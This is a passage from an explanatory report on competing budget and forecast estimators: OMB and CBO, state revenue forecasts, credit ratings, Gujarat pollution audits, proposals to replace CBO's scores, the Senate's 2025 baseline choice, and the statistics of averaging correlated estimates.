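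The pattern of results is more convincing than the individual numbers. Engstrom and Kernell found partisan differences in the agencies' estimates of the president's proposals but not in their baseline projections, which give politicians less to argue about. Revenue estimates showed no such pattern, perhaps because the Treasury publishes revenue projections too. If that explanation is right, a third source helped prevent partisan differences between the other two.

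Both agencies faced pressure. David Stockman, who ran OMB under President Reagan, later boasted of adjusting numbers to strengthen the President's position. In 1998, Speaker Newt Gingrich threatened to review CBO's structure and funding because Republicans considered its revenue estimates too cautious. But a gap between the two agencies can't show which one gave in, or whether either did. A president facing a hostile Congress might also propose budgets that are harder to estimate.

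Neither study measures the benefit in Milgrom and Roberts's theory, in which rivals help the decision-maker even if they don't become more honest. In 1990, CBO estimated that the president's budget would produce a deficit $73 billion larger than OMB had predicted a month earlier. Before CBO existed, Congress would have seen only OMB's number. Rivalry can therefore make Congress better informed without making OMB more accurate, if members know how to use both estimates.

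### Why state forecasts look different

State governments forecast their tax revenue before they write their budgets, and they find out fairly soon how accurate they were. Bretschneider and colleagues used three surveys of the states to study errors in forecasts of total revenue and sales tax revenue (*Political and organizational influences on the accuracy of forecasting state government revenues*, 1989). Forecasts were more accurate in states where competing agencies made independent forecasts, and more accurate still where the state had a formal procedure for combining them.

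Forecasts were less accurate where one party or ideology dominated and, more surprisingly, in states that used outside expert advisers. The advice wasn't necessarily bad, since states may call in advisers because their revenue is hard to predict. Similarly, states that set up competing agencies may also have better staff, which could partly explain why their forecasts were more accurate.

Another study from the same year, Cassidy, Kamlet and Nagin's *An empirical examination of bias in revenue forecasts by state governments* (1989), found no systematic relationship between forecast errors and political or institutional factors. The 23 states it examined underestimated their revenue by only 0.5 percent from 1978 to 1987. The two studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. A state that forecasts 5 percent too much one year and 5 percent too little the next has no bias,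 but its forecasts aren't accurate. Competition could reduce the size of such errors without changing the average error. Still, the evidence from the states is more mixed than the first study alone suggests.

If competition does help the states, there are several possible reasons why it didn't help OMB. One is that the studies made different comparisons. Krause and Douglas compared one agency before and after it gained a rival, while Bretschneider and colleagues compared states with different arrangements.

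States also have more reason to settle their disagreements. In many of them, a group of officials and economists must agree on a single official forecast. In Washington, the President can use OMB's figures while Congress uses CBO's. Having to agree on one number gives opponents a reason to examine each other's assumptions, which may explain why political division looks helpful in the states and harmful in Washington.

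A bad forecast may also hurt state politicians more. Krause, Lewis and Douglas (2012), in *Politics Can Limit Policy Opportunism in Fiscal Institutions*, note that 49 states have some legal requirement to balance their budgets. A state that overestimates its revenue may therefore have to cut spending or raise taxes mid-year. Within four months of the start of fiscal year 1982, Ohio officials had to admit that they expected a $1 billion deficit. The legislature passed cuts and temporary tax increases, and voters gave the governor's office to the other party that year.

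Shkurti and Winefordner (1989), in *The politics of state revenue forecasting in Ohio, 1984-1987*, drew on their own experience preparing the state's revenue estimates. They concluded that forecasts can be accurate even in a highly partisan setting if the officials involved see a political advantage in unbiased numbers. Ohio's officials probably did see that advantage after 1982.

Evidence from many states also suggests that consequences for politicians matter. Krause and colleagues studied official forecasts from 1987 to 2008 and found that the most cautious came from governors who could keep running for reelection. Where governors faced term limits, and so might be gone when the money ran short, executive forecasts were no more cautious than those of legislatures. Legislatures were more cautious when the two parties divided control than when one party ran both chambers. However, a governor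 who always expects too little revenue is cautious but not accurate.

None of this protected the states from a shock that most forecasters missed. In fiscal year 2009, 38 states overestimated their revenue and had to make more than $31 billion in mid-year adjustments.

### Fitch's entry into credit rating

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated credit rating for decades, and regulators often argued that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this claim by studying the rise of Fitch as a serious third competitor. In the typical industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied widely by industry. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in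 air, water, truck and pipeline transport.

Becker and Milbourn compared the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave when Fitch was strong in an industry with those they gave when it was weak. The older agencies' ratings rose as Fitch's market share grew. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine after stricter controls for differences between companies. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

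The ratings also became less informative. They explained less of the difference in interest rates between bonds, and S&P's ratings predicted default less well. In one version of the analysis, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated safer where competition was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where competition was high.

Estimate shopping probably didn't cause the decline. Moody's and S&P rate nearly every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the company pays, so companies can't hide a bad rating by refusing to buy it. Becker and Milbourn instead attribute the decline to agencies caring less about their reputations. Agencies protect their reputations to earn future profits, and a new competitor reduces those profits. The companies they rate still pay their fees, so generous ratings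 become relatively more attractive.

Fitch did not enter industries at random, so the comparison could be misleading. For example, Fitch might have grown fastest where defaults were hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn checked this by predicting defaults from companies' accounts, and the predictions were just as accurate where competition was high. They also got similar results when they predicted Fitch's later growth from its 1995 market shares alone. These checks make the result more credible, although some other difference between industries could still explain part of it.

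Other kinds of experts have responded better to competition. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Hong and Kacperczyk that found benefits from competition among stock analysts. Investors who use the analysts' recommendations indirectly pay for them, and anyone can soon check a short-term prediction, whereas a bond rating may take ten or twenty years to prove right or wrong. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study of insurance companies in which S&P's entry as a second rating agency made ratings more informative. A second rater may therefore help even if a third does harm, and they suggest that concern for reputation works best when competition is modest.

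### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to do audits. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 for a typical textile plant, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

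Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
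- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also had engineers recheck some plants under the old system, where auditors did not know their readings might be rechecked. There, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a reading met the pollution standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because they attracted less attention than very low ones.

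Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to make such a false report. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully when the researchers had assigned them, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from a better group of auditors. The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

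Audit firms in Gujarat already competed hard on price before the experiment, and there were 42 of them in its first year. But plants wanted cheap reports showing that they had passed, so auditors competed to sell those. The experiment kept many competing auditors but stopped plants from choosing among them, and the bonuses gave auditors a reason to compete on accuracy instead.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some rechecking. Without rechecking, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

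### Who selects, who pays and who looks back

In the cases that went well, the person under review usually had little control over the reviewer, and someone soon checked the reviewer's work against what happened.

| Case | Who selects the checker? | Who pays? | Does anyone compare the verdict with the outcome? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State revenue forecasts | State law or officials | The state | Yes, when the revenue arrives | Competition helped in one study, no pattern in another |
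| OMB and CBO | The President and congressional leaders choose their own agency's director | The federal government | Often for baselines, rarely for proposals | OMB did not improve, and gaps grew under divided government |
| Corporate bond ratings | Two agencies rate nearly every public bond | Usually the company under review | Yes, but often years later | Ratings rose and became less informative |
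| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Rarely | 29 percent of audits falsely reported compliance |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Yes, for a fifth of readings, usually within weeks | False reports fell by 80 percent |

The bond ratings suggest that payment can cause trouble even when the person under review can't choose the reviewer. Public funding doesn't remove the problem, because politicians can pressure an agency through appointments and its budget. Five cases can't show which of these arrangements matters most, and they involve very different kinds of work. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading two weeks later, but nobody can observe what the deficit would have been without a law.

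### Donors, users and think tanks

Donors fund the unofficial estimators, while politicians and journalists choose which estimates to use. The estimators therefore don't depend on a bill's sponsor the way Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants. A philanthropy that funds a center for several years isn't buying a particular score.

A donor can still stop giving, and a group that expects this may avoid unwelcome results without being asked. Donors can also have a large effect without changing any estimates, by supporting economists whose views they already share. Separating this effect from pressure on the results would take something like Gujarat's random assignment. To run such a test, funders could pay randomly chosen estimators a fixed fee to score the same bill and have an independent group check the work.

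Users have a wide choice of estimates. A supporter of the House's 2025 tax bill could quote the Tax Foundation on economic feedback and an opponent could quote the Budget Lab, even if both groups had done honest work. Because the Tax Foundation's model doesn't include crowding out, a member of Congress who wants a tax cut to look good for growth can probably tell which group to ask before anyone produces an estimate.

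But unlike the companies in the model by Bolton and colleagues, the bill's sponsors couldn't hide the other estimates. Outside groups publish without the sponsors' permission, and CRFB put the competing estimates in one table. When estimates are public, shopping for a favorable one therefore works mainly on people who don't see the others.

Members of Congress can shop for a favorable estimate more easily while a bill is still in draft. Penn Wharton and JCT keep their early estimates for members confidential, so a member who dislikes a result never has to mention it. This confidentiality lets members discover that an idea is bad and drop it without embarrassment, but it also means the public can't tell how many versions or estimators a member tried first.

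Think tanks do worst at checking their forecasts against outcomes once they are known. If few people know whose forecasts were accurate, concern for reputation gives them little reason to be accurate. A think tank may then build its reputation on being quick, easy to understand or useful to one side.

Rival estimators seem better at catching errors that someone can demonstrate immediately. McBride's list of the provisions that the White House Council of Economic Advisers had ignored is a good example. He works at the Tax Foundation, which favors lower taxes, so he had little ideological reason to criticize the White House's numbers. Milgrom and Roberts's theory works well for this sort of dispute, because anyone could check the omissions against the bill, but much less well for disputes over crowding out, where neither side can prove its assumption to the other.

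The damage from estimate shopping also depends on whether the chosen number has official force. If a senator quotes a favorable think tank, opponents can quote another one. But in 2025, Senate leaders used the Budget Committee chair's authority to choose a different baseline, which affected whether their bill complied with the budget rules, and a rival estimate could not undo that choice. A bill that would let committee chairs choose an accounting firm to score legislation raises the same concern, because people who want legislation to pass could also pick who estimates its cost.

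## Could outside estimates replace the official score?

Republican members of the House proposed replacing CBO's cost estimates with figures from outside the government in 2017 and 2025, but neither proposal has become law. The 2017 plan would have combined scores from four think tanks. The 2025 bill would let the chair of a committee hire an accounting firm to score the committee's own legislation.

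### The Meadows amendment

In July 2017, as Republicans in Congress tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act (ACA), some of them attacked CBO over its estimates of the repeal bills. All eight former CBO directors wrote to congressional leaders in protest, according to Government Executive's *House Lawmakers to CBO Analysts* (2017).

Representative Mark Meadows, who chaired the conservative House Freedom Caucus, joked that CBO made a weatherman's ten-day forecast look accurate. Talking Points Memo's *House GOP Targets Non-Partisan CBO For Staffing And Funding Cuts* quotes his proposal that CBO merge think tanks' scores into a "composite score". His amendment would have abolished CBO's Budget Analysis Division, with its 89 employees and $15 million in salaries. CBO's director would have performed the division's duties "solely by facilitating and assimilating scoring data" from the Heritage Foundation,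 the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the Brookings Institution and the Urban Institute.

The House never voted on that text. Meadows was relying on the Holman rule, which lets members use spending bills to cut particular government jobs or salaries. McPherson, in *House to vote on CBO staff cuts because AHCA score ‘flawed’*, reports that the Rules Committee blocked his amendment because it also dictated how CBO should analyze bills. The committee allowed a vote on a version by Representative Morgan Griffith, which would have abolished the division but did not mention the think tanks. It failed 116 to 309, according to Bill Sponsor's *House Amendment 217 to House Bill 3219* (2017). Hong (2017), in *They can’t even cut $15 million*, a column in favor of the cut, reports that 120 Republicans joined every Democrat in voting no.

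The vote is weak evidence of what the House thought about combining outside estimates. Griffith had said publicly that he wanted CBO to become an aggregator, but some Republicans opposed his amendment for other reasons. Representative Tom Cole called it "petty and arbitrary" because the House had held no hearing and CBO's employees had no chance to defend themselves.

### An accounting firm instead of CBO

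Representative Claudia Tenney introduced H.R. 2524, the U.S. House of Representatives' *REPEAL CBO Requirements Act* (2025), in March 2025. Its full title describes CBO's work as "Exploitative Partisan Estimates." Under the bill, the chair of any committee except Appropriations could have one of the ten largest accounting firms registered with the federal board that oversees auditors prepare an estimate of a bill the committee had approved. The firm's number would replace CBO's for enforcing budget rules, including pay-as-you-go and the limits on reconciliation bills. CBO could then not prepare its usual estimate of the same bill.

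The text doesn't specify who would pay the firm, which baseline it should use or whether anyone would have to publish its work. It also doesn't mention JCT, so it is unclear whose estimate would count for a tax bill. Congress Docket (2025) lists no action on the bill since the House referred it to two committees on the day Tenney introduced it.

### The case against CBO

Griffith based his case on missed forecasts. In a statement in InsuranceNewsNet's *Griffith Introduces Amendment to Reform Congressional Budget Office* (2017), he said CBO had overestimated enrollment in the ACA's insurance exchanges by millions. He also said that CBO had expected a wireless spectrum sale to have no net effect on revenue, but that the sale earned the government $40 billion. Meadows complained that CBO kept basing new scores on assumptions that had already failed.

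libertylensecon, an economics newsletter that wants to reform the official scorekeepers rather than replace them, made a broader case in 2025. CBO and JCT had estimated that the energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act would cost about $370 billion over ten years, while Goldman Sachs later put the cost at about $1.2 trillion. The newsletter also says CBO underestimated corporate tax revenue after the 2017 tax law, and that such errors tend to favor Democratic priorities. It adds that outsiders can't test many of the assumptions behind a score that can decide whether a bill passes. By then, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was saying that CBO had "a long history of just being flat wrong".

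Griffith was right about the exchanges, but his remedy probably wouldn't have helped. The Urban Institute, one of the four think tanks in the Meadows amendment, had made much the same mistake as CBO. A composite estimate would have been more accurate than CBO's only if the other three had produced far lower numbers.

A few famous failures are also weak evidence that CBO is biased. For example, its 2010 forecast of the ACA's insurance subsidies was too high, which made that part of a Democratic law look more expensive than it was. A fair test would include the many laws that have been forgotten because their scores caused no trouble.

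The complaint about secrecy has more merit, especially for JCT, but H.R. 2524 would not fix it. A chair could replace a partly documented public estimate with an unpublished one from a private firm that has no record of scoring bills accurately.

### A former director's reply

In 2017, Donald Marron, a former acting director of CBO, was working at the Urban Institute, which the Meadows amendment would have given an official role. He still called the amendment "a terrible idea" in a reply on the Tax Policy Center's website.

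One reason was the amount of work. CBO expected to publish official scores of more than 600 pieces of legislation over the following year. In one week it had covered subjects from flood insurance to sanctions on Russia. CBO published 779 estimates in 2025, or about three every working day. At the end of that year, it was still working on bills about AM radio in cars, grazing to reduce wildfire risk, and moving the National Woman's Relief Corps to Murphysboro, Illinois.

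Outside groups choose which bills to study, and few would choose minor ones. Even for the House's 2025 tax and spending bill, Penn Wharton relied on CBO for most committees' totals. Marron accepts that think tanks could expand if someone paid them, but Congress would then be paying four institutions to build much of the capacity it already has at CBO.

Marron also pointed to the thousands of confidential estimates that CBO gives members while they draft legislation. Urban and Penn Wharton already do some of this work, but he argued that drafting goes best when members deal directly with the analysts who will later produce the official score. A member who tested an idea with Urban would have learned only one of the four numbers in Meadows's composite.

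That is a good argument for having one official scorekeeper, but the scorekeeper doesn't have to be CBO. Under H.R. 2524, a committee chair could work through drafts with the accounting firm, and other members might know even less than they do now. Representative Glenn Grothman complained to CBO that members can be "operating in the dark" when a committee considers a bill, because CBO's informal estimates may not reach all of them. CBO replied in *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) that it gives preliminary information about a public proposal to any member who asks.

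Marron considered CBO's loyalty to a single client the most important difference. Congress sets CBO's priorities and backs its requests to federal agencies for data, while think tanks have other projects and funders. Large accounting firms have a more serious conflict of interest, because they sell tax advice to companies that tax legislation affects.

But not every member of Congress gets the same service from CBO. The Budget Act gives priority to the budget, appropriations and tax-writing committees, and individual members get help as time allows. CBO has about 270 employees and says it would need a much larger budget to meet all of the members' requests.

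CBO also follows Congress's budget rules even when it disagrees with them. CBPP, which cited Marron's reply, adds that CBO's approach makes competing proposals comparable. Without common rules, a composite score can combine estimates of different things and be meaningless. For example, averaging the Tax Foundation's $4.0 trillion estimate for the taxes in the House's 2025 bill with AEI's $2.4 trillion estimate for the whole bill gives $3.2 trillion, which isn't an estimate of either. The Meadows amendment gave CBO's director no power to make the think tanks estimate the same thing.

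Marron's last point is the strongest objection to the Meadows amendment. Outside researchers often start from CBO's baseline and use its scores to model alternatives. In a letter opposing the cut, two advocacy groups, the R Street Institute and Demand Progress, pointed out that the division Meadows wanted to abolish produces the spending projections in that baseline. The amendment would therefore have removed a main input to the estimates that were supposed to replace CBO's. If each think tank had then made its own baseline, the four scores would have measured the same bill against four different sets of projections.

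H.R. 2524 avoids most of this problem because CBO would still publish a baseline and would stop scoring only the bills that committee chairs sent to outside estimators.

### Who would control the number?

The Meadows amendment's fixed list of estimators had an advantage over letting a bill's sponsor choose them, because the sponsor could not have left out an unfriendly one. The list was politically mixed, with two institutions on the right and two that observers usually place at the center or on the left.

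The amendment didn't specify how to combine the scores, so the director could have averaged them, picked the middle or given one institution more weight. The critics disliked one agency's power over legislation, but their plan left one official to decide how to interpret four conflicting scores. The amendment also didn't cover bills that only one think tank, or none, had scored, and the word "solely" would have prevented the director from filling the gap.

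H.R. 2524 would let the chair of the committee that approved a bill choose who estimates its cost, much as Gujarat's polluting plants used to choose their own auditors. The chair usually wants the bill to pass, and H.R. 2524 doesn't stop a chair from sounding out several firms before hiring one.

Suppose a bill will cost $100 billion, and ten honest firms make independent errors with a standard deviation of $20 billion. On average, the lowest of the ten estimates would be about $69 billion. In practice the firms would share data and methods, so their estimates would probably be closer together and the chair would gain less by choosing the lowest. But the lowest estimate would still tend to be too low, even if no firm tried to please anyone.

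Barring CBO from scoring the same bill makes this worse, because members would have no official estimate to compare with the firm's. A bill that let chairs publish a firm's estimate beside CBO's would raise much less concern. Members could then ask why the two estimates differed, and CBO's would still be the official one.

### The Senate's choice of baseline in 2025

Keeping CBO as the only official scorer doesn't prevent politicians from choosing a favorable number. Section 312 of the Budget Act makes the Budget Committees responsible for the estimates that Congress uses to enforce budget rules. H.R. 2524 would have amended this section to let the committees use an accounting firm's figures. Three months after Tenney introduced the bill, Senate Republicans got a much more favorable number from CBO itself, without changing the law.

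The House's tax and spending bill was then before the Senate, where Republicans wanted to make the 2017 tax cuts permanent. Measured against current law, this would break the Byrd rule by raising deficits after the ten-year window. Lindsey Graham, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, used Section 312 to set a current-policy baseline, so extending the tax cuts counted as costing nothing.

Swagel (2025) explained in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* that CBO had prepared two estimates, one of them relative to a baseline that Graham had adjusted. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of an Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2025) labels the adjusted version the baseline for budget enforcement in the Senate.

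| Baseline for the Senate bill | Effect on deficits through 2034, without interest |
|---|---|
| Current policy, as Graham set it | Reduces them by about $0.5 trillion |
| Current law | Increases them by nearly $3.3 trillion |

The two estimates of the same bill differ by about $3.8 trillion. The change of baseline seems to have confused the press. Fortune (2025) reported the current-policy figure of $507.6 billion as a cost, while the Associated Press (2025) reported it as a reduction in deficits, which is also how CRFB read it.

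Democrats objected on the Senate floor that the bill broke the Byrd rule. Senator Bill Hagerty, who was presiding, said the chair had to rely on the Budget Committee's determinations. According to The Hill's *Graham claims sole authority to decide if GOP megabill complies with budget*, Hagerty would uphold a budgetary objection only if Graham said there was a violation. Senator Chuck Schumer appealed the ruling, according to the Congressional Record (2025) for June 30, but the appeal did not stop the bill.

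Republicans argued that Section 312 gives the chairman authority over the baseline. Democrats had asked for a meeting with the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on its rules, but a committee spokesperson told Deseret News (2025) that it was unnecessary. *Byrd Blindside* (2025), an analysis by the law firm KJK, notes that this approach also spared Republicans from overruling the parliamentarian if she decided against them.

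Republicans also had reason to call the rules uneven, because the "current-law" baseline treats expiring tax cuts and spending programs differently. Assuming that expiring programs would continue added $1.8 trillion to projected spending for 2026 to 2035 in CBO's January 2025 baseline, including $1.1 trillion for food assistance. CBO must also assume that certain expiring excise taxes continue, but that added only $0.4 trillion to revenue.

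Democrats called the new baseline "magic math" that hid the cost of the tax cuts. Their case is stronger when we consider the 2017 and 2025 scores together. In 2017, Congress made the individual tax cuts expire after 2025, which kept the cost of later years out of the score. If the 2025 score treats an extension as free, neither bill's score includes the cost of those later years.

House Budget Committee Democrats (2025) added that the assumptions about expiring provisions were inconsistent. The Senate bill had its own temporary tax breaks, such as deductions for tips and overtime. If expiring tax cuts are assumed to continue, a consistent estimate would also count the cost of those deductions after their official end date.

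At least one Republican also wanted the older method. In July, Representative David Schweikert offered an amendment that would have required CBO and JCT to estimate the bill's tax provisions against current law (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1*, 2025).

### How the other figure stayed in view

Outside estimators made the bill's cost hard to hide, despite the Senate's choice of a current-policy baseline. As soon as CBO published the current-policy score, CRFB's *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt* converted it back to current law. CRFB counted about $4.45 trillion of net tax cuts and nearly $300 billion of new spending, subtracted nearly $1.5 trillion of spending cuts, and added almost $700 billion of interest. The Tax Foundation, which supports lower taxes, had also measured the Senate's draft against current law, so the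 larger figure did not come only from the bill's opponents.

CBO deserves at least as much credit. Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, asked about the current-law estimate and got an answer on June 29, the day after CBO published the current-policy score. The Associated Press reported CBO's finding that the bill's tax title would increase deficits after 2034 under the usual method. If a chair had hired an accounting firm under H.R. 2524, CBO could not have prepared its usual estimate of the bill, and Merkley might have had no official figure to ask for.

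Neither CRFB nor Merkley could change the ruling, because only Graham's baseline counted. Marron had praised CBO for following Congress's rules even when it disagrees with them. This usually protects CBO from charges of favoritism, but it also lets whoever writes the rules change the official result without persuading any analysts, so a member who wants a different number may not need to abolish CBO or hire a rival.

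### Opening the official models

Congress could also keep the official score and let outsiders test how CBO produced it. Representative Warren Davidson and Senator Mike Lee have regularly introduced the CBO Show Your Work Act since 2017. According to libertylensecon, the act would require CBO to publish every model and data-preparation routine it uses to estimate the effects of legislation. In 2025, a broader Senate budget bill, S. 2090, contained a section with a similar aim.

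With a working model, an outsider could find a coding mistake or see how much a score depends on one doubtful assumption. Leading economics journals already require authors to publish the material needed to reproduce their results. CBO posts some of its code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but libertylensecon counts only four models there in 2023 and two more over the next two years.

The code CBO has released has been useful. The Budget Lab at Yale built an open-source tax model from CBO's code for taxes on capital. Anyone can use CBO's model of health insurance premiums to reproduce its projections. CBO has also published the code it uses to evaluate the accuracy of its budget projections, so outsiders can check that record themselves.

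CBO says it wants to release more but lacks the time. Its models range from spreadsheets to large simulations, and many change often. Analysts would have to prepare public versions while also answering Congress. Director Phillip Swagel told the House Budget Committee that work on the 2025 tax bill had left few resources for new releases. libertylensecon replies that the duty could start with regular reports and bills with a large effect, perhaps 0.1 percent of GDP, or roughly $30 billion a year.

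Another worry is that members would use a public model to write bills that score well but work badly. libertylensecon answers that congressional staff already do this by asking for repeated estimates after small changes. Publishing the model could make this easier, but it would also let opponents run the same tests and point out what a drafter had done, which they can't do when the earlier estimates are confidential.

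Confidential data are a harder problem. CBO uses tax records, health records and business information that it isn't allowed to disclose. Leaving the data out of a release isn't always enough, because some models would let users work backward from published projections to the confidential inputs. For example, if a model multiplied a drug's confidential price by the number of prescriptions, and CBO had published the total spending, anyone who knew the number of prescriptions could divide the total by it to find the price.

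The Show Your Work Act would let CBO withhold protected data if it listed the variables, cited the law that prevents disclosure and published summary statistics, such as averages and correlations. Outsiders could then create artificial records with similar properties and run CBO's code from start to finish. This would let them check whether the code works and examine its assumptions, but it wouldn't reliably reproduce the score. Revenue from a tax on the highest incomes, for example, depends on a small number of unusual taxpayers, and artificial records based on averages and correlations may not resemble them. Publishing summary statistics in place of the data also wouldn't protect the data when the model itself reveals its inputs.

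CBO suggests that Congress could give independent researchers legal access to more of the restricted data, including tax data. libertylensecon proposes a permanent ombudsman who would confirm that CBO and JCT were withholding only what the law protects, and might later check important models. Giving a few researchers secure access would probably test the scores better, because they could rerun the estimates with the real records.

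Open models could also make outside estimates less independent. CRFB's tariff estimate matched CBO's after CRFB adopted CBO's model. Such a match can confirm that both groups ran the model correctly, but not that its assumptions are right. Outside estimators would need to keep their own models as well as test CBO's.

The Show Your Work Act would also leave out much of what outsiders most want to examine, because it applies to CBO's models but not JCT's.

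## How should conflicting estimates be combined or reconciled?

The obvious way for a member of Congress to combine six honest estimates of the same bill is to average them, which may be what Representative Meadows had in mind when he proposed a "composite score". Averaging often works, but budget estimators share so much data and theory that it probably helps less than averaging six independent estimates would.

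### When averaging helps

Suppose a bill will really cost $100 billion, and two estimators put the cost at $90 billion and $130 billion. Their average, $110 billion, is off by $10 billion. The following identity holds for any set of estimates:

*squared error of the average = average squared error of the estimates − spread.*

The spread is the average squared distance between the estimates and their average. Here the squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500. Each estimate is 20 away from the average, so the spread is 400. Subtracting 400 from 500 leaves 100, which is the squared error of the averaged estimate, because that estimate is off by 10.

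The spread can't be negative, so by this measure the average is never worse than the estimates typically are, but it can easily be worse than the best one. If the two estimates had been $110 billion and $150 billion, the average would have been off by $30 billion and the lower estimate by only $10 billion. Averaging is therefore most useful to someone who can't tell which estimator is best, and it works well when some estimates are too high and others too low.

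Wide disagreement doesn't make an average more trustworthy, though. The second pair of estimates has the same spread as the first, but its average is three times as far from the truth.

### When estimators share their mistakes

Suppose that n estimators are equally good, each with a typical error of s (a standard deviation), and that none of them tends to be too high or too low over many bills. Let r be the correlation between any two estimators' errors on the same bill. If r is zero, one estimator's error gives no clue to another's. If r is one, they all make the same error. The variance of the average's error is then

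*s² × (r + (1 − r) / n).*

Adding estimators shrinks only the second term. The table applies the formula to estimators with a typical error of $500 billion.

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of six estimates' average | Independent estimators they are worth | Typical error with unlimited estimators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $204 billion | 6.0 | zero |
| 0.3 | $323 billion | 2.4 | $274 billion |
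| 0.7 | $433 billion | 1.3 | $418 billion |
| 1 | $500 billion | 1.0 | $500 billion |

Six estimators whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3 independent ones, and hiring a hundred more would hardly help. The same arithmetic applies to advisers who learned from the same sources, including AI models.

Shared errors also make the estimates look more reliable than they are. With a correlation of 0.7, the six estimates would have a standard deviation of only about $274 billion around their average. A reader who assumed the errors were independent would divide that by the square root of six and conclude that the average was accurate to within about $112 billion, roughly a quarter of its true typical error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true cost would lie outside the range of the six estimates about 45 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent if the errors were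 independent.

Nobody can calculate the real correlation without a record of many forecasts and outcomes, which no one appears to keep, so 0.7 is only an illustration. The correlation is probably high, because most of the unofficial estimators rely on CBO's economic forecasts, and CBO and CRFB both overestimated tariff revenue in 2025. Richard Stern, the Heritage Foundation analyst who compared the models to cars of the same make with different trim, also told Fox Business that averaging their estimates could be useful. But his comparison suggests that averaging may not help much, because it doesn't remove errors that all the models share.

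### Should better estimators get more weight?

In 1969, the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger proposed weighting forecasts according to their past errors. Suppose two estimators have typical errors of $400 billion and $600 billion, and their errors are independent. The best combination gives the first estimator 69 percent of the weight and has a typical error of $333 billion. A simple average has a typical error of $361 billion, only $28 billion more.

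If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the simple average has a typical error of $463 billion, which is worse than the first estimator alone. The best weight on the second estimator is then slightly below zero, so the user can more or less ignore it. Correlation can therefore make averaging a mistake when one estimator is clearly better than the other.

To give one estimator more weight than another, the user has to know which is better and by how much. With only a few past bills to learn from, someone could easily mistake a lucky estimator for a good one and choose weights that are less accurate than equal weights. This probably explains why simple averages have done well in practice. Robert Clemen concluded in a 1989 review of the research that simple methods of combining forecasts often work reasonably well compared with complicated ones. Boyd and Dadayan (2014), in *State Tax Revenue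 Forecasting Accuracy*, consider the evidence for combining forecasts overwhelming, even when the method is simple. They add that combining reduces the number of extreme errors, which matters more to a budget office than a small improvement in an ordinary year.

Most of that research concerns business and economic forecasts, such as next year's growth, where the outcome soon becomes known. Budget estimates for large bills can rarely be checked against outcomes. Weighting those estimates equally is a reasonable default, mainly because nobody has the evidence to justify other weights.

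### Figures that should not be averaged

Averaging estimates can cancel their errors only if they are all estimates of the same quantity. CBO's two scores of the Senate's 2025 bill used different baselines, so averaging them would cancel no error and would give a figure that is wrong under either baseline.

Averaging two scenarios can make sense if the weights are probabilities. Penn Wharton scored the House version of the bill once as written and once with its temporary provisions made permanent. Someone who thought the two outcomes equally likely could reasonably take the midpoint as the expected cost. But they should then defend the equal weights as a prediction about what Congress will do.

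### Putting the estimates side by side

The simplest alternative to averaging conflicting estimates is to list them side by side in a table. When the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB) compared six dynamic estimates of the House bill, it warned that the modelers had evaluated different parts of the bill in different ways. The table was still useful because the estimates agreed on some conclusions. All six estimators expected output to rise in the early years, and none expected the bill to pay for itself or to change the average annual growth rate by more than a few hundredths of a percentage point over the decade.

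A reader could therefore reject the claim that growth would cover the bill's cost without deciding which model was right. The six models shared assumptions, so they could still all have underestimated growth. But even the Tax Foundation, the most optimistic of the six about growth, expected growth to recover less than a quarter of the cost of the tax cuts. For the claim to be true, that estimate would have had to be far too low.

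A table takes little time or money to make, and nobody has to agree to take part, but the reader has to work out why the numbers differ. CRFB put its warning about coverage in the text, so a politician who quotes one row of the table can easily leave it out.

### Nine models of the same tax reform

Modelers can learn more about why they disagree by estimating the same policy from the same starting point. JCT organized such an exercise in 1996, when members of Congress were considering replacing the income tax. Twelve modelers, using nine models of the economy, met several times over a year (Joint Committee on Taxation 2003). They all used the same baseline forecast and reform proposals, and they presented the results at a symposium in January 1997.

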